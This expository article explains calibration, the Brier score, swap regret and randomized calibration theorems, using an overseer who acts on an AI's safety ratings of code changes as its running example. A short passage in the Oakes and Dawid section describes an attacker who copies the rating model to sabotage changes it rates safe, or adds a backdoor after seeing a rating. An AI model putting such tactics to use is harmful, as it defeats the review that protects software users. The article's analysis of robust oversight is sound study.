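# Calibration, multicalibration and swap regret as foundations for trustworthy AI predictions

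## Forecasts, calibration and regret: the basic ideas

A probability forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives any particular probability, the event happens in that fraction of them. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast and on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Weather forecasters were comparing their forecasts with observed frequencies by 1950, and statisticians built a theory of calibration in the 1980s. Game theorists then found a close link between calibration and regret, which measures how much better a decision maker could have done in hindsight. Since 2018, computer scientists have developed much more demanding versions of calibration. This work matters to anyone who has to act on forecasts without being able to check each one.

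Suppose an AI system reads every proposed change to a software company's code and reports a probability that the change is safe, meaning that it will cause no failure once it runs. An overseer, who may be a person, a team or an institution, must approve or reject each change and has no time to verify the probability.

Companies already work in roughly this way. At a large, unnamed technology company described in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, and a small fraction cause outages. At Amazon's Prime Video, Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested a model that looks for risky changes in the code itself. The model caught 83% of them on average across two datasets. Meta lets some changes through without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk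 Code Review at Meta*, describe a system, RADAR, that had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. A change must pass a series of filters, including a learned risk score and a language model's review of the code with a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10.

Meta's two numbers both differ somewhat from what the overseer in the example receives. RADAR uses the risk score as a percentile. A change that passes the 20th-percentile threshold is among the safest fifth, but its percentile doesn't show how often such changes fail. (Adams and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing that threshold.) To get a probability, someone would have to match each score to a failure rate.

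### The reference class problem

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose the AI gives a change a 90% chance of being safe, and the change then brings down a server. The forecast may still have been good, since it implied a 10% chance of failure. Nor would the forecast have been proved right if the change had run smoothly.

We can look at how often similar changes were safe, but the answer depends on which changes we count as similar. Suppose a bot wrote this change and it touches the payment code. Past changes by bots were safe 98% of the time, and past changes to the payment code were safe 80% of the time. No bot has touched the payment code before, so it is unclear which rate applies to this change.

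What philosophers call the reference class problem arises when a case belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, and the event has a different frequency in each. This definition comes from *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025), which illustrates the problem with an old puzzle about gatecrashers. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only 10 of them paid. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian, and the data give no reason to prefer any of the three figures.

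The problem remains with narrower groups. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within the next 12 months. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then add diet and exercise. Each new detail makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until only Sam is left. The death rate is not guaranteed to stabilize as the group shrinks.

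An overseer can measure only averages over reasonably large groups, but these are enough to catch a bad model. If a model's forecasts for payment-code changes average 95% and only 80% of those changes prove safe, the model is wrong, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, even though nobody can tell which individual forecasts were at fault. Roth and Tolbert add that making many predictions helps. If two models both look accurate, but on some 2,000 changes one forecasts a 90% chance that they are safe and the other 60%, the overseer can measure what share of those changes prove safe, and that share cannot match both models. The overseer cannot run this test on Alfred alone.

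Philosophers still disagree about what a probability means when it is assigned to a single case. Dawid holds that objective individual risks do not exist, and would judge forecasts only against outcomes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) leaves more room for calling a risk the individual's own, provided everyone understands that it depends on a model. It also proposes justifying and evaluating policies rather than single actions. The two views have much the same practical consequence for the overseer, who should ask how the policy "approve whatever the AI rates above 90%" performs over many changes.

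### How the overseer learns what happened

Any such test needs outcomes, and overseers differ a good deal in how they get them. Three situations call for different methods:

- Outcomes arrive later for every case. The change runs, and within some weeks it has caused a failure or it has not. Weather forecasting is the classic example.
- The overseer can establish outcomes for a sample, at a cost. Engineers might spend a day each on 200 randomly chosen changes, looking for hidden security flaws that would not show up in ordinary use.
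- The overseer never sees true outcomes, only a judge's verdict. The judge might be a senior engineer or another AI model asked whether the code is sound, with nothing further to compare the answer against.

Real systems mix outcomes with judges' verdicts. Meta records production incidents and reverts (cases in which engineers undo a change), so outcomes arrive later, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these records are imperfect. Engineers fix some faults without declaring an incident, undo some changes as a precaution, and can struggle to tell which change caused the damage when several go live close together. The language model's 8 out of 10 is a judge's verdict. Forecasts can match a judge's verdicts closely and still be wrong about safety wherever the judge is wrong.

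RADAR is also an example of how easily outcome data can mislead. Its changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which partly explains their low failure rate, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of this selection from the quality of the review.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Write p for the forecast that a change is safe, and let y be 1 if the change turns out safe and 0 if it does not. The cases that received the same forecast value v form a level set. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

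Pr(y = 1 given p = v) = v.

Real forecasters miss this by some margin, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each level set, take the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each by the share of cases in its level set:

ECE = Σᵥ Pr(p = v) × |Pr(y = 1 given p = v) − v|.

The cumulative calibration error of a record of T forecasts is T times its ECE. ECE remains the standard starting point, although it has known flaws. For example, a tiny change in the forecasts can make it jump.

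Calibration doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposed code changes are safe. Forecaster A says 50% every time. Forecaster B says 90% on 500 changes, of which 450 are safe, and 10% on the other 500, of which 50 are safe. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B clearly knows something about code and A may know nothing. They can both be calibrated even when A says 50% and B says 90% about the same change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) attributes this to their averaging over different level sets, the groups of changes that receive the same forecast.

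The Brier score distinguishes A from B. It is the average of (p − y)², so 0 is perfect and lower is better. A is off by 0.5 on every change and scores 0.25. B is off by 0.1 on 900 changes and by 0.9 on 100, so it scores (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.09.

Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. Squared error has this property because a forecaster who believes the chance is q and announces p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p = q. Brier wrote that anyone who tries to beat the system by announcing only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". His version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the score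 used today. He tested it on ten real forecasts, and it had rained on 3 of the 10 occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The Brier score splits exactly into two parts. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two jobs: sorting cases into bins (their word for level sets) and putting a number on each bin as its label. Write f(v) for the fraction of safe changes in the bin labeled v. Then:

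- the calibration score is the average of (p − f(p))², and measures how wrong the labels are;
- the refinement score is the average of (y − f(p))², and measures how mixed the cases are within each bin;
- the Brier score is the sum of the two.

The calibration score is computed like ECE but with squared gaps instead of absolute ones, so each is zero exactly when the other is. Changing the bins' labels does not change refinement, as long as different bins keep different labels. For example, a third forecaster, C, has the same refinement as B but is miscalibrated. C sorts the changes exactly as B does, but says 75% and 25% where B says 90% and 10%, so its forecasts are too close to 50%.

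| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 75% and 25% | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1125 |

C is the only one of the three that is not calibrated, yet its Brier score is less than half of A's. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. Brier had similarly argued that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, since the most useful ones are usually close to 0 or 1.

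The Brier score also has limitations. Gopalan and Hu note that a poor score does not show whether the forecaster is weak or the outcomes are close to random. The score also doesn't help the overseer decide what to do with a forecast of "75%". Calibration is the relevant property for that decision.

### Acting on forecasts: best response and regret

The overseer now has a third option, also available in Meta's system, of holding the change for a human reviewer. In this example, running a safe change gains 10 points, running an unsafe one loses 40, and a review loses 6 but always reaches the right answer.

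| Action | Change is safe | Change is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −40 |
| Hold for review | +4 | −6 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if we treat the forecast as the true probability. At a forecast of 90%, approving is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points on average and holding for review is worth 3, so the overseer approves. With these payoffs, the best response is to approve above 85%, hold for review between 60% and 85%, and reject below 60%.

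An overseer who best-responds to B approves 500 changes and rejects 500, earning 450 × 10 − 50 × 40 = 2,500 points. With A, the best response is to reject everything, which earns 0 points. With C, the overseer holds 500 changes for review and rejects the rest, earning 450 × 4 − 50 × 6 = 1,500 points. C sorts the changes as well as B does, but the overseer earns 1,000 points less with C because its forecasts are underconfident.

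Regret puts a number on losses like this one by comparing what the overseer earned with what some simple alternative would have earned on the same cases. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, distinguish two kinds. External regret compares the record with the best single action, used every time. Internal regret compares it with a modified record in which one action consistently replaces another, for example "every time you held a change for review, approve it instead". Swap regret goes further and allows a separate replacement for every action at once. If aₜ is the action in round t and u(a, yₜ) is what action a would have earned there, then

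swap regret = the maximum over all rules φ of Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)],

where φ assigns a replacement, possibly the same action, to each action. Dividing by the number of rounds gives the average per case.

The overseer who relied on C shows why the distinction matters. Approving everything would have lost 15,000 points, holding everything for review would have lost 1,000, and rejecting everything would have earned 0. The overseer earned 1,500, more than any of these, and so has no external regret. Swap regret is 1,000, because approving the 500 changes that went to review would have earned another 1,000 points. Internal regret is also 1,000, because only one replacement helps. If 400 of the 500 rejected changes had also been safe, sending all 500 to review would have earned another 1,000 points. Swap regret would then be 2,000, while internal regret, which allows only one replacement,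 would stay at 1,000.

An overseer has no swap regret if, for each action they took, no other action would have been better on average over the occasions when they took it. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, use the example of a doctor with no swap regret. On average, antibiotics were the best choice for the patients who got them, and surgery was the best choice for the patients who had it. Calibration and low swap regret imply each other, in a sense that needs some care to state. They also share a weakness, since the overseer who follows A has no swap regret but earns nothing.

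### Online and batch settings

Guarantees about calibration and regret come in two forms, depending on where the cases come from.

In the batch setting, cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The forecaster learns from a sample with known outcomes, and the guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution. The software company would have to assume that next month's changes will resemble last month's. That assumption would have been risky at Meta. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, that the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled, and that AI agents were responsible for most of the growth.

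The online setting drops that assumption. Forecasts come one at a time. In each round the forecaster sees the new change, announces a probability, and then learns the outcome. An adversary who knows everything that has happened so far may choose that outcome. In *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*, Foster and Vohra describe the corresponding problem for decisions, in which the decision maker has to act before knowing anything about the state of the world, even probabilities. A guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds even if there is no real opponent, such as when the bots are upgraded, the company changes programming language, or the engineers start to write code differently because of the forecasts. However, the guarantee covers only the sequence of cases that occurred, not the next case.

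Gopalan and Hu observe that calibration is easy in the batch setting, because the forecaster can estimate the overall frequency and announce it every time, as A does. It is harder online, because the forecaster does not know that frequency in advance and the adversary can change it in response to the forecasts.

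## 1982 to 1998: can a forecaster always be calibrated?

An honest forecaster who announces 70% presumably expects the event to happen about 70% of the time. Dawid proved a strong version of this for coherent Bayesian forecasters in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is coherent if no combination of bets they consider fair is certain to lose money, which implies that their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A Bayesian starts with a probability for every possible course of events, and each day announces the conditional probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far.

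A critic may test this forecaster on days chosen by a rule that uses anything known the day before, including the forecast. The rule cannot use the day's outcome, because the critic could then pick only the dry days. By Dawid's theorem, the forecaster gives probability 1 to passing the test, meaning that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the average of y − p over those days tends to 0. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the rule selects the days with forecasts near some value v.

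The proof relies on the forecaster's belief that each error y − p is zero on average, whatever happened before. A critic who selects days using past information is then like a gambler choosing when to bet on a fair coin, and gains no advantage. Dawid divides the error on the kth selected day by k and adds up the results. The kth term has a variance of at most 1/(4k²), so the variance of the sum never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. The sum therefore converges to a finite value, which can happen only if the average error tends to 0.

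A forecaster can pass the ordinary test and still fail on the days picked out by some selection rule. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. If the share of rainy days settles at 30%, so do the forecasts, and the forecaster is calibrated. But if rain comes in spells, it will rain on far more than 30% of the days that follow a rainy day, and a critic who selects those days will find the forecasts too low.

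Dawid later concentrated on computable rules, which a computer program could carry out. There are only countably many of them, so the forecaster can be certain of passing all these tests at once, as Dawid (2004) explains in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) had shown that any two forecasters who pass them all must agree in the long run. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee such agreement, as forecasters A and B showed earlier. A would fail the test that selects the code changes B rates at 90%, because A gives all of them 50%. Dawid suggested treating the agreed values as the objectively correct probabilities for that sequence of outcomes, relative to the information that the forecasters use, but no general computable procedure can find these values.

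### What the forecaster's certainty is worth

The probability of 1 in Dawid's theorem reflects the forecaster's own beliefs, which may have little to do with the weather. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and so is certain of being calibrated, but will probably make a wrong forecast within days.

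A coherent forecaster also cannot treat a bad record as evidence of miscalibration. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives tomorrow's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it, and that over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, these results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so a coherent forecaster must attribute the record to luck, even though most people would conclude that the forecasts are too low. Similarly, a forecaster whose 30% forecasts have come true 20% of the time cannot start saying 20% instead. The forecaster already knew about that record when arriving at 30%, and cannot coherently give one event two probabilities on the same information.

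Dawid found this hard to accept. He held that nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen, and that miscalibration clearly could. He concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system, and modify or replace them when the record contradicts them, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane was less troubled. To have the beliefs the theorem assumes, a person would have to anticipate every future observation and discovery and decide in advance how to respond to each. No human can do this, but he saw no reason why someone who had done it should change anything later.

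Belot sharpened the conflict in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) by proving that any given forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences of outcomes, in the topological sense of "typical". A Bayesian is therefore certain that the actual sequence belongs to a topologically negligible set. This suggests that the forecaster's certainty needs some support from outside the forecaster's own beliefs. It doesn't show that the forecaster will fail in practice, because sequences that are typical in this sense are not necessarily likely.

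### The adversary that defeats every fixed rule

Dawid thought it doubtful but not impossible that a forecaster could have beliefs that produce calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such beliefs exist. In his proof, the probability of the event depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, when the forecast is 80%, the event has a 20% chance of happening, so it happens on about 20% of those days.

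Dawid, replying to Oakes, used a simpler adversary, who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the idea back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. It is easy to calculate how badly the forecaster does:

- If a forecast value v is below 0.5, the event happens every time the forecaster uses it. The gap between forecast and frequency is 1 − v, which is more than 0.5.
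- If v is 0.5 or more, the event never happens when the forecaster uses it. The gap is v, which is at least 0.5.

Each round therefore adds at least 0.5 to the cumulative calibration error, so the error is at least T/2 after T rounds.

The argument applies to any deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not. The adversary doesn't need to see the forecasts, because anyone who knows a deterministic method and the past can work out the next forecast. For example, an attacker with a copy of the AI model that rates code changes can run it on each change in advance, sabotage those it rates as at least 50% likely to be safe, and leave the others alone. Adjusting the model's forecasts in light of past failures wouldn't solve the problem if the adjustment were deterministic and the attacker could copy that too.

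### Randomizing the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. For any ε > 0, the calibration error falls below ε with probability at least 1 − ε once the record is long enough. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the outcomes arise. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Foster and Vohra had written it up as a technical report in 1991.

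The theorem does not contradict Oakes and Dawid, because its adversary has less information. The adversary may know all past forecasts and outcomes and the forecaster's method, including the probability of each possible forecast in the coming round. The adversary may also randomize, but must fix the outcome before seeing the forecast drawn. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, describe the two moves as simultaneous. Belot notes that if the adversary could see the forecast first, randomizing would not help the forecaster, because the rule "below one half" would work as well as before.

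In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) use a remark by the statistician Mark Schervish to explain why randomizing helps a forecaster. Nature can easily produce outcomes that make one forecaster look bad, but this gets harder as the same outcomes have to make more forecasters look bad. Randomizing helps because a forecaster who does it is in effect many forecasters at once.

Whether the restriction on the adversary is realistic depends on the case. The outcome may depend on earlier forecasts but not on the random choice of the current one. Rain meets this condition because it does not depend on the forecast at all. A flaw that was already in the code when the AI rated it also meets the condition, as long as its author could not see the rating in advance. The condition fails if an attacker can submit a change, read the rating and then decide whether to add a backdoor. It also fails if engineers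 test a change less carefully because the AI has just rated it 95% safe.

### The minimax proof

Hart's proof, which he found in 1995, treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an adversary and applies John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. That theorem covers games in which two players each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random, which is called playing a mixed strategy. If the forecaster has a reply to each of the adversary's mixed strategies that keeps the expected calibration error below a certain level, then by the theorem the forecaster has a single mixed strategy that keeps the expected error below that level against every adversary.

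Hart points out that this kind of inference is usually a fallacy, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children. The inference fails if the players cannot randomize. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins show the same side. That player can always win if they know what the other will show, but neither heads nor tails wins against both.

Because of the theorem, we only need to solve a much easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's mixed strategy. The proof goes as follows.

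1. **Make the game finite.** Fix the number of rounds, T, and allow only m forecast values, the midpoints of m equal intervals between 0 and 1. With m = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.
2. **Forecast with inside knowledge.** After any history, the adversary's mixed strategy implies some probability q that the event will happen next. The forecaster announces the allowed value p that is nearest to q.
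3. **Bound the rounding error.** Since p and q differ by at most 1/(2m), rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the cumulative calibration error.
4. **Bound the sampling error.** Frequencies also differ from probabilities by chance. Each y − q is zero on average and has a variance of at most 1/4, and the chance errors in different rounds are uncorrelated. Over n cases with the same forecast, they therefore add up to about ½√n at most. The total over all m values is largest when the forecaster uses each value T/m times, which gives m × ½√(T/m) = ½√(mT).
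5. **Choose m.** The expected error is at most T/(2m) + ½√(mT). A finer grid reduces the first term but increases the second, because it leaves fewer cases for each value. With m = T^(1/3), each term equals ½T^(2/3), and the total is T^(2/3).
6. **Remove the inside knowledge.** The forecaster can achieve this error against any mixed strategy that it knows. By the minimax theorem, it has a randomized strategy that achieves the same error against every adversary without knowing the adversary's strategy.

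For a million forecasts, T^(1/3) is 100 and the bound is 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast. Much coarser and much finer grids both give worse bounds:

| Forecast values (m) | Rounding error | Sampling error | Total | Per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 | 0.016 |

The best grid has about 159 values, but it lowers the total error only to about 9,450. A deterministic forecaster facing Dawid's adversary would have a total error of at least 500,000.

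Dividing by T gives a bound on the expected ECE of T^(−1/3), which shrinks slowly. It is 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts, and halving it takes eight times as many. For a record as long as Meta's 535,290 reviewed changes, it would be about 0.012. Because ECE is an average over all forecasts, even a small value can hide a large local error. For example, ECE can be 0.01 even if the AI rates 1% of changes near 100% safe and all of them turn out unsafe. Dai and Fishelson have lowered the exponent 2/3 to about 0.663.

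### A method for producing the forecasts

The minimax proof shows that a good strategy exists but doesn't provide one. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method simple enough to carry out by hand. The method is almost identical to the first one Foster and Vohra found in 1991, but their original proof that it worked was very long.

David Blackwell's theorem of 1956 concerns repeated games in which each round pays a player a list of numbers instead of a single number. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the player wants the average of these points to approach a target set, whatever the opponent does. Suppose that the average so far is a point a outside the target, that b is the nearest point of the target, and that a plane passes through b at right angles to the line from a to b. If the target is convex (it contains the straight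 line between any two of its points), it lies entirely on the far side of this plane from a. Blackwell proved that if, for every such a, some randomized move has an expected payoff on the plane or beyond it, whatever the opponent does, then the player can approach the target by repeatedly making such moves.

To apply this to calibration, Foster divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and forecasts only their midpoints. For each interval, the forecaster keeps track of two numbers. The excess is the number of events beyond what the interval's upper end allows, and the deficit is the number missing compared with its lower end. The target is to have no excess or deficit anywhere, so that every observed frequency lies inside its interval. In each round the forecaster follows one of two rules:

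- If some interval has neither an excess nor a deficit, forecast its midpoint.
- Otherwise, find two neighboring intervals of which the lower has an excess and the upper has a deficit, and choose at random between their midpoints.

Such neighbors always exist when the second rule applies. The lowest interval cannot have a deficit, because no frequency is below 0, so it must have an excess. Similarly, the highest interval must have a deficit. Somewhere from the lowest interval to the highest, an interval with an excess must therefore be followed by one with a deficit.

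The forecaster chooses each midpoint with probability proportional to the error in the other interval. This rule follows Carvajal (2009), who corrected an apparent misprint in Foster's version in *Statistical calibration*. Suppose there are ten intervals. The event has happened 60 times after 100 forecasts of 45%, which is 10 more than the 50 allowed by the upper end of that interval. It has happened 30 times after 100 forecasts of 55%, which is 20 fewer than the 50 required by the lower end of that interval. The forecaster then says 45% with probability 20/30 and 55% with probability 10/30.

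If the event happens, a forecast of 45% raises the excess from 10 to 10.5, while a forecast of 55% lowers the deficit from 20 to 19.5. Each change affects the distance to the target in proportion to its size times the size of the existing error. The expected harm, 2/3 × 10 × 0.5, and the expected benefit, 1/3 × 20 × 0.5, are both about 3.3, so they cancel. If the event does not happen, the excess falls and the deficit grows, and the effects cancel again. The adversary gains nothing from either choice, as Blackwell's theorem requires.

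The errors can still grow through random fluctuation, but only slowly. The sum of their squares rises by at most a constant per round on average, so after T rounds the excesses and deficits across m intervals total at most order √(mT). Using interval midpoints adds at most T/(2m) more. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, notes that balancing these two terms again gives about T^(1/3) intervals and an error of order T^(2/3).

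Foster's forecaster corrects its forecasts using its own record, which Dawid's coherent Bayesian must not do. The method uses no other information, and Carvajal stresses that it learns nothing about the future and only makes up for past inaccuracies.

The method also needs very little randomness. Foster says the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast". With 100 intervals, the forecaster might choose at random between 84.5% and 85.5%. This choice can affect whether the overseer approves or reviews a change, because 85% is the threshold for approval under the payoffs used earlier. But if about 85% of such changes are safe, the overseer loses almost nothing either way, because approval and review are then each worth about 2.5 points.

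## 1997 to 2007: why calibration and low swap regret imply each other

A forecaster can stay calibrated against any adversary. This matters for decisions because an overseer who best-responds to perfectly calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, whatever their payoffs are. Conversely, if nobody who best-responds to a forecaster's predictions has swap regret, the forecaster must be perfectly calibrated. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit this observation to a 1999 paper by Foster and Vohra. Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so the useful versions of these statements are approximate.

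### From calibration to low swap regret

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the forecasts' ECE is at most e. Then an overseer who best-responds to the forecasts earns, on average, at most 2e less per case than they would with any other rule that uses only the forecast. The proof follows Collina and colleagues, who compare the real world with an imaginary one in which every forecast is exactly right.

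Let u(a, q) be the expected payoff of action a when a change is safe with probability q, so u(a, q) = q × u(a, 1) + (1 − q) × u(a, 0). Let f(v) be the fraction of changes with forecast v that are safe. Let b be the best response to v, and let c be the action that a rival rule takes at v.

1. For any action a, u(a, q) is a straight line in q, and its two ends differ by at most 1. Moving from probability f(v) to probability v therefore changes the expected payoff by at most the gap |f(v) − v|.
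2. The overseer takes action b on all of these changes, so they earn u(b, f(v)) on average. By step 1, this is at least u(b, v) minus the gap.
3. Since b is the best response to v, u(b, v) is at least u(c, v).
4. By step 1 again, u(c, v) is at least u(c, f(v)) minus the gap, and u(c, f(v)) is what the rival rule really earns.
5. Together, these steps show that b earns at most two gaps less than c. The average gap, weighted by how often the forecaster uses each value, is the ECE, so the average loss is at most 2e.

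Swap regret is a special case. A swap replaces each action with another, and the overseer's action depends only on the forecast, so the swapped action does too. Average swap regret is therefore at most 2e.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the overseer earns 1 point for guessing correctly whether a change is safe, and the AI always says 51% when only 41% of changes are safe. The overseer guesses "safe" every time and earns 0.41 points on average, while guessing "unsafe" would earn 0.59. The loss of 0.18 is close to the limit of 0.20. Often, though, the loss is much smaller than the limit. Forecaster C had an ECE of 0.15 and the payoffs in that example spanned 50 points, so the limit was 2 × 0.15 × 50 = 15 points per change, but the overseer lost only 1 point per change.

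Step 2 assumes that the overseer always responds to the same forecast with the same action, which matters when two actions tie. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) gives an example based on matching pennies. Both players always forecast a 50% chance of heads, which makes heads and tails equally good, and both alternate between tails and heads. Their forecasts are calibrated and every move is a best response. But the coins match in every round, so one player always loses, and would have won every time by swapping heads and tails. A fixed rule for breaking ties removes the problem.

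### From low swap regret to calibration

Low swap regret in a single decision problem doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose that the overseer who relied on C could only approve or reject changes. C says 75% for changes that are safe 90% of the time, and 25% for changes that are safe 10% of the time. Whatever the payoffs, the overseer approves above some threshold:

- With a threshold between 25% and 75%, the overseer approves the first group and rejects the second, which is correct.
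- With a threshold above 75%, the overseer rejects everything. Approving everything instead would not help, because only half of all changes are safe.
- With a threshold below 25%, the overseer approves everything, and rejecting everything would not help either.

C therefore causes no swap regret in any problem with two actions. The fault appeared earlier only because the overseer had a third action, holding a change for review, which they used only for the 75% forecasts. A swap could then correct the response to those forecasts without changing the response to the others.

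To catch every miscalibrated forecaster, we need a decision problem in which each forecast value leads to its own action. Squared loss provides one. The overseer's action is to name a probability a, and the loss is (a − y)². The best response to a forecast of v is to name v, as Brier's argument showed. Among the changes with forecast v, the average loss from naming a is

(a − f(v))² + f(v)(1 − f(v)).

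Swapping v for f(v) removes the first term, which lowers the average loss on that level set by (v − f(v))². This reduction is positive whenever the level set is miscalibrated. The best swap corrects all the level sets at once and lowers the overall average loss by exactly the calibration score, which is 0.0225 for C.

The average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap, so the calibration score is at least ECE². So if average swap regret under squared loss is at most s, ECE is at most √s. This bound is weaker than the one in the other direction. An ECE of 0.01 guarantees swap regret of at most 0.02 in every problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, but guaranteeing an ECE of 0.01 this way requires swap regret under squared loss of at most 0.0001.

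Hu and Wu prove matching bounds on the most that any decision maker with such payoffs can lose through miscalibration. This maximum loss is at least ECE² and at most 2 × ECE, so ECE can greatly overstate the harm that miscalibration does to decisions.

### A calibrated forecaster built from a decision learner

The same argument gives a way to produce calibrated forecasts, which Foster and Vohra use in the appendix of their 1997 paper. The only allowed forecasts are 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and each one is an action. In each round, a learning algorithm picks a forecast p, possibly at random, and incurs the loss (p − y)². The algorithm only has to keep its swap regret low and does not need to measure calibration.

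Suppose average swap regret is s. The observed frequency f(v) may not be an allowed forecast, but some allowed forecast lies within 1/(2m) of it. Replacing v with that forecast would reduce average squared error by at least (v − f(v))² − 1/(4m²) on the rounds where v was used, so the calibration score is at most s + 1/(4m²). For example, with m = 10 and s = 0.0025, the calibration score is at most 0.005 and ECE is at most about 0.07. If s goes to zero as the record grows, the forecaster can use a finer grid so that both terms in the bound go to zero.

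### Correlated equilibrium

Foster and Vohra were mainly interested in games whose players forecast each other's moves. Game theorists often expect players to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and each one's strategy is a best response to the others'. Many learning rules fail to reach one. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a weaker condition, correlated equilibrium. A referee draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and privately tells each player which move to make. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A player can disobey by choosing a replacement for each instructed move, so this means that no player has swap regret.

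Foster and Vohra illustrate this with a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Two players, Row and Column, each pick 1, 2 or 3. Row wins a point if the numbers match. Column wins a point if Column's number is one higher than Row's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. Each cell shows Row's points, then Column's.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
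| **Row plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players pick each number a third of the time and win 1/3 of a point per round on average. Both do better if a referee chooses with equal probability among the six cells in which somebody wins and tells each player which number to play. If the referee tells Row to play 1, Row knows that Column is playing 1 or 2, each with probability 1/2. Playing 1 and playing 2 each win half the time, and playing 3 never wins, so Row has no reason to disobey. The other instructions work the same way, and each player wins 1/2 of a point per round on average.

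Foster and Vohra proved that if each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and best-responds to them, breaking ties in a fixed way, then the observed frequencies of the pairs of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria, without a referee to coordinate the players. To see why, consider the rounds in which Row played move 1. In each of these rounds, move 1 was a best response to Row's forecast. Because the forecasts were calibrated, the frequencies of Column's moves in these rounds match the average of the forecasts. A move that is a best response to each of several forecasts is also a best response to their average, so move 1 was a best response to the actual frequencies of Column's moves in these rounds.

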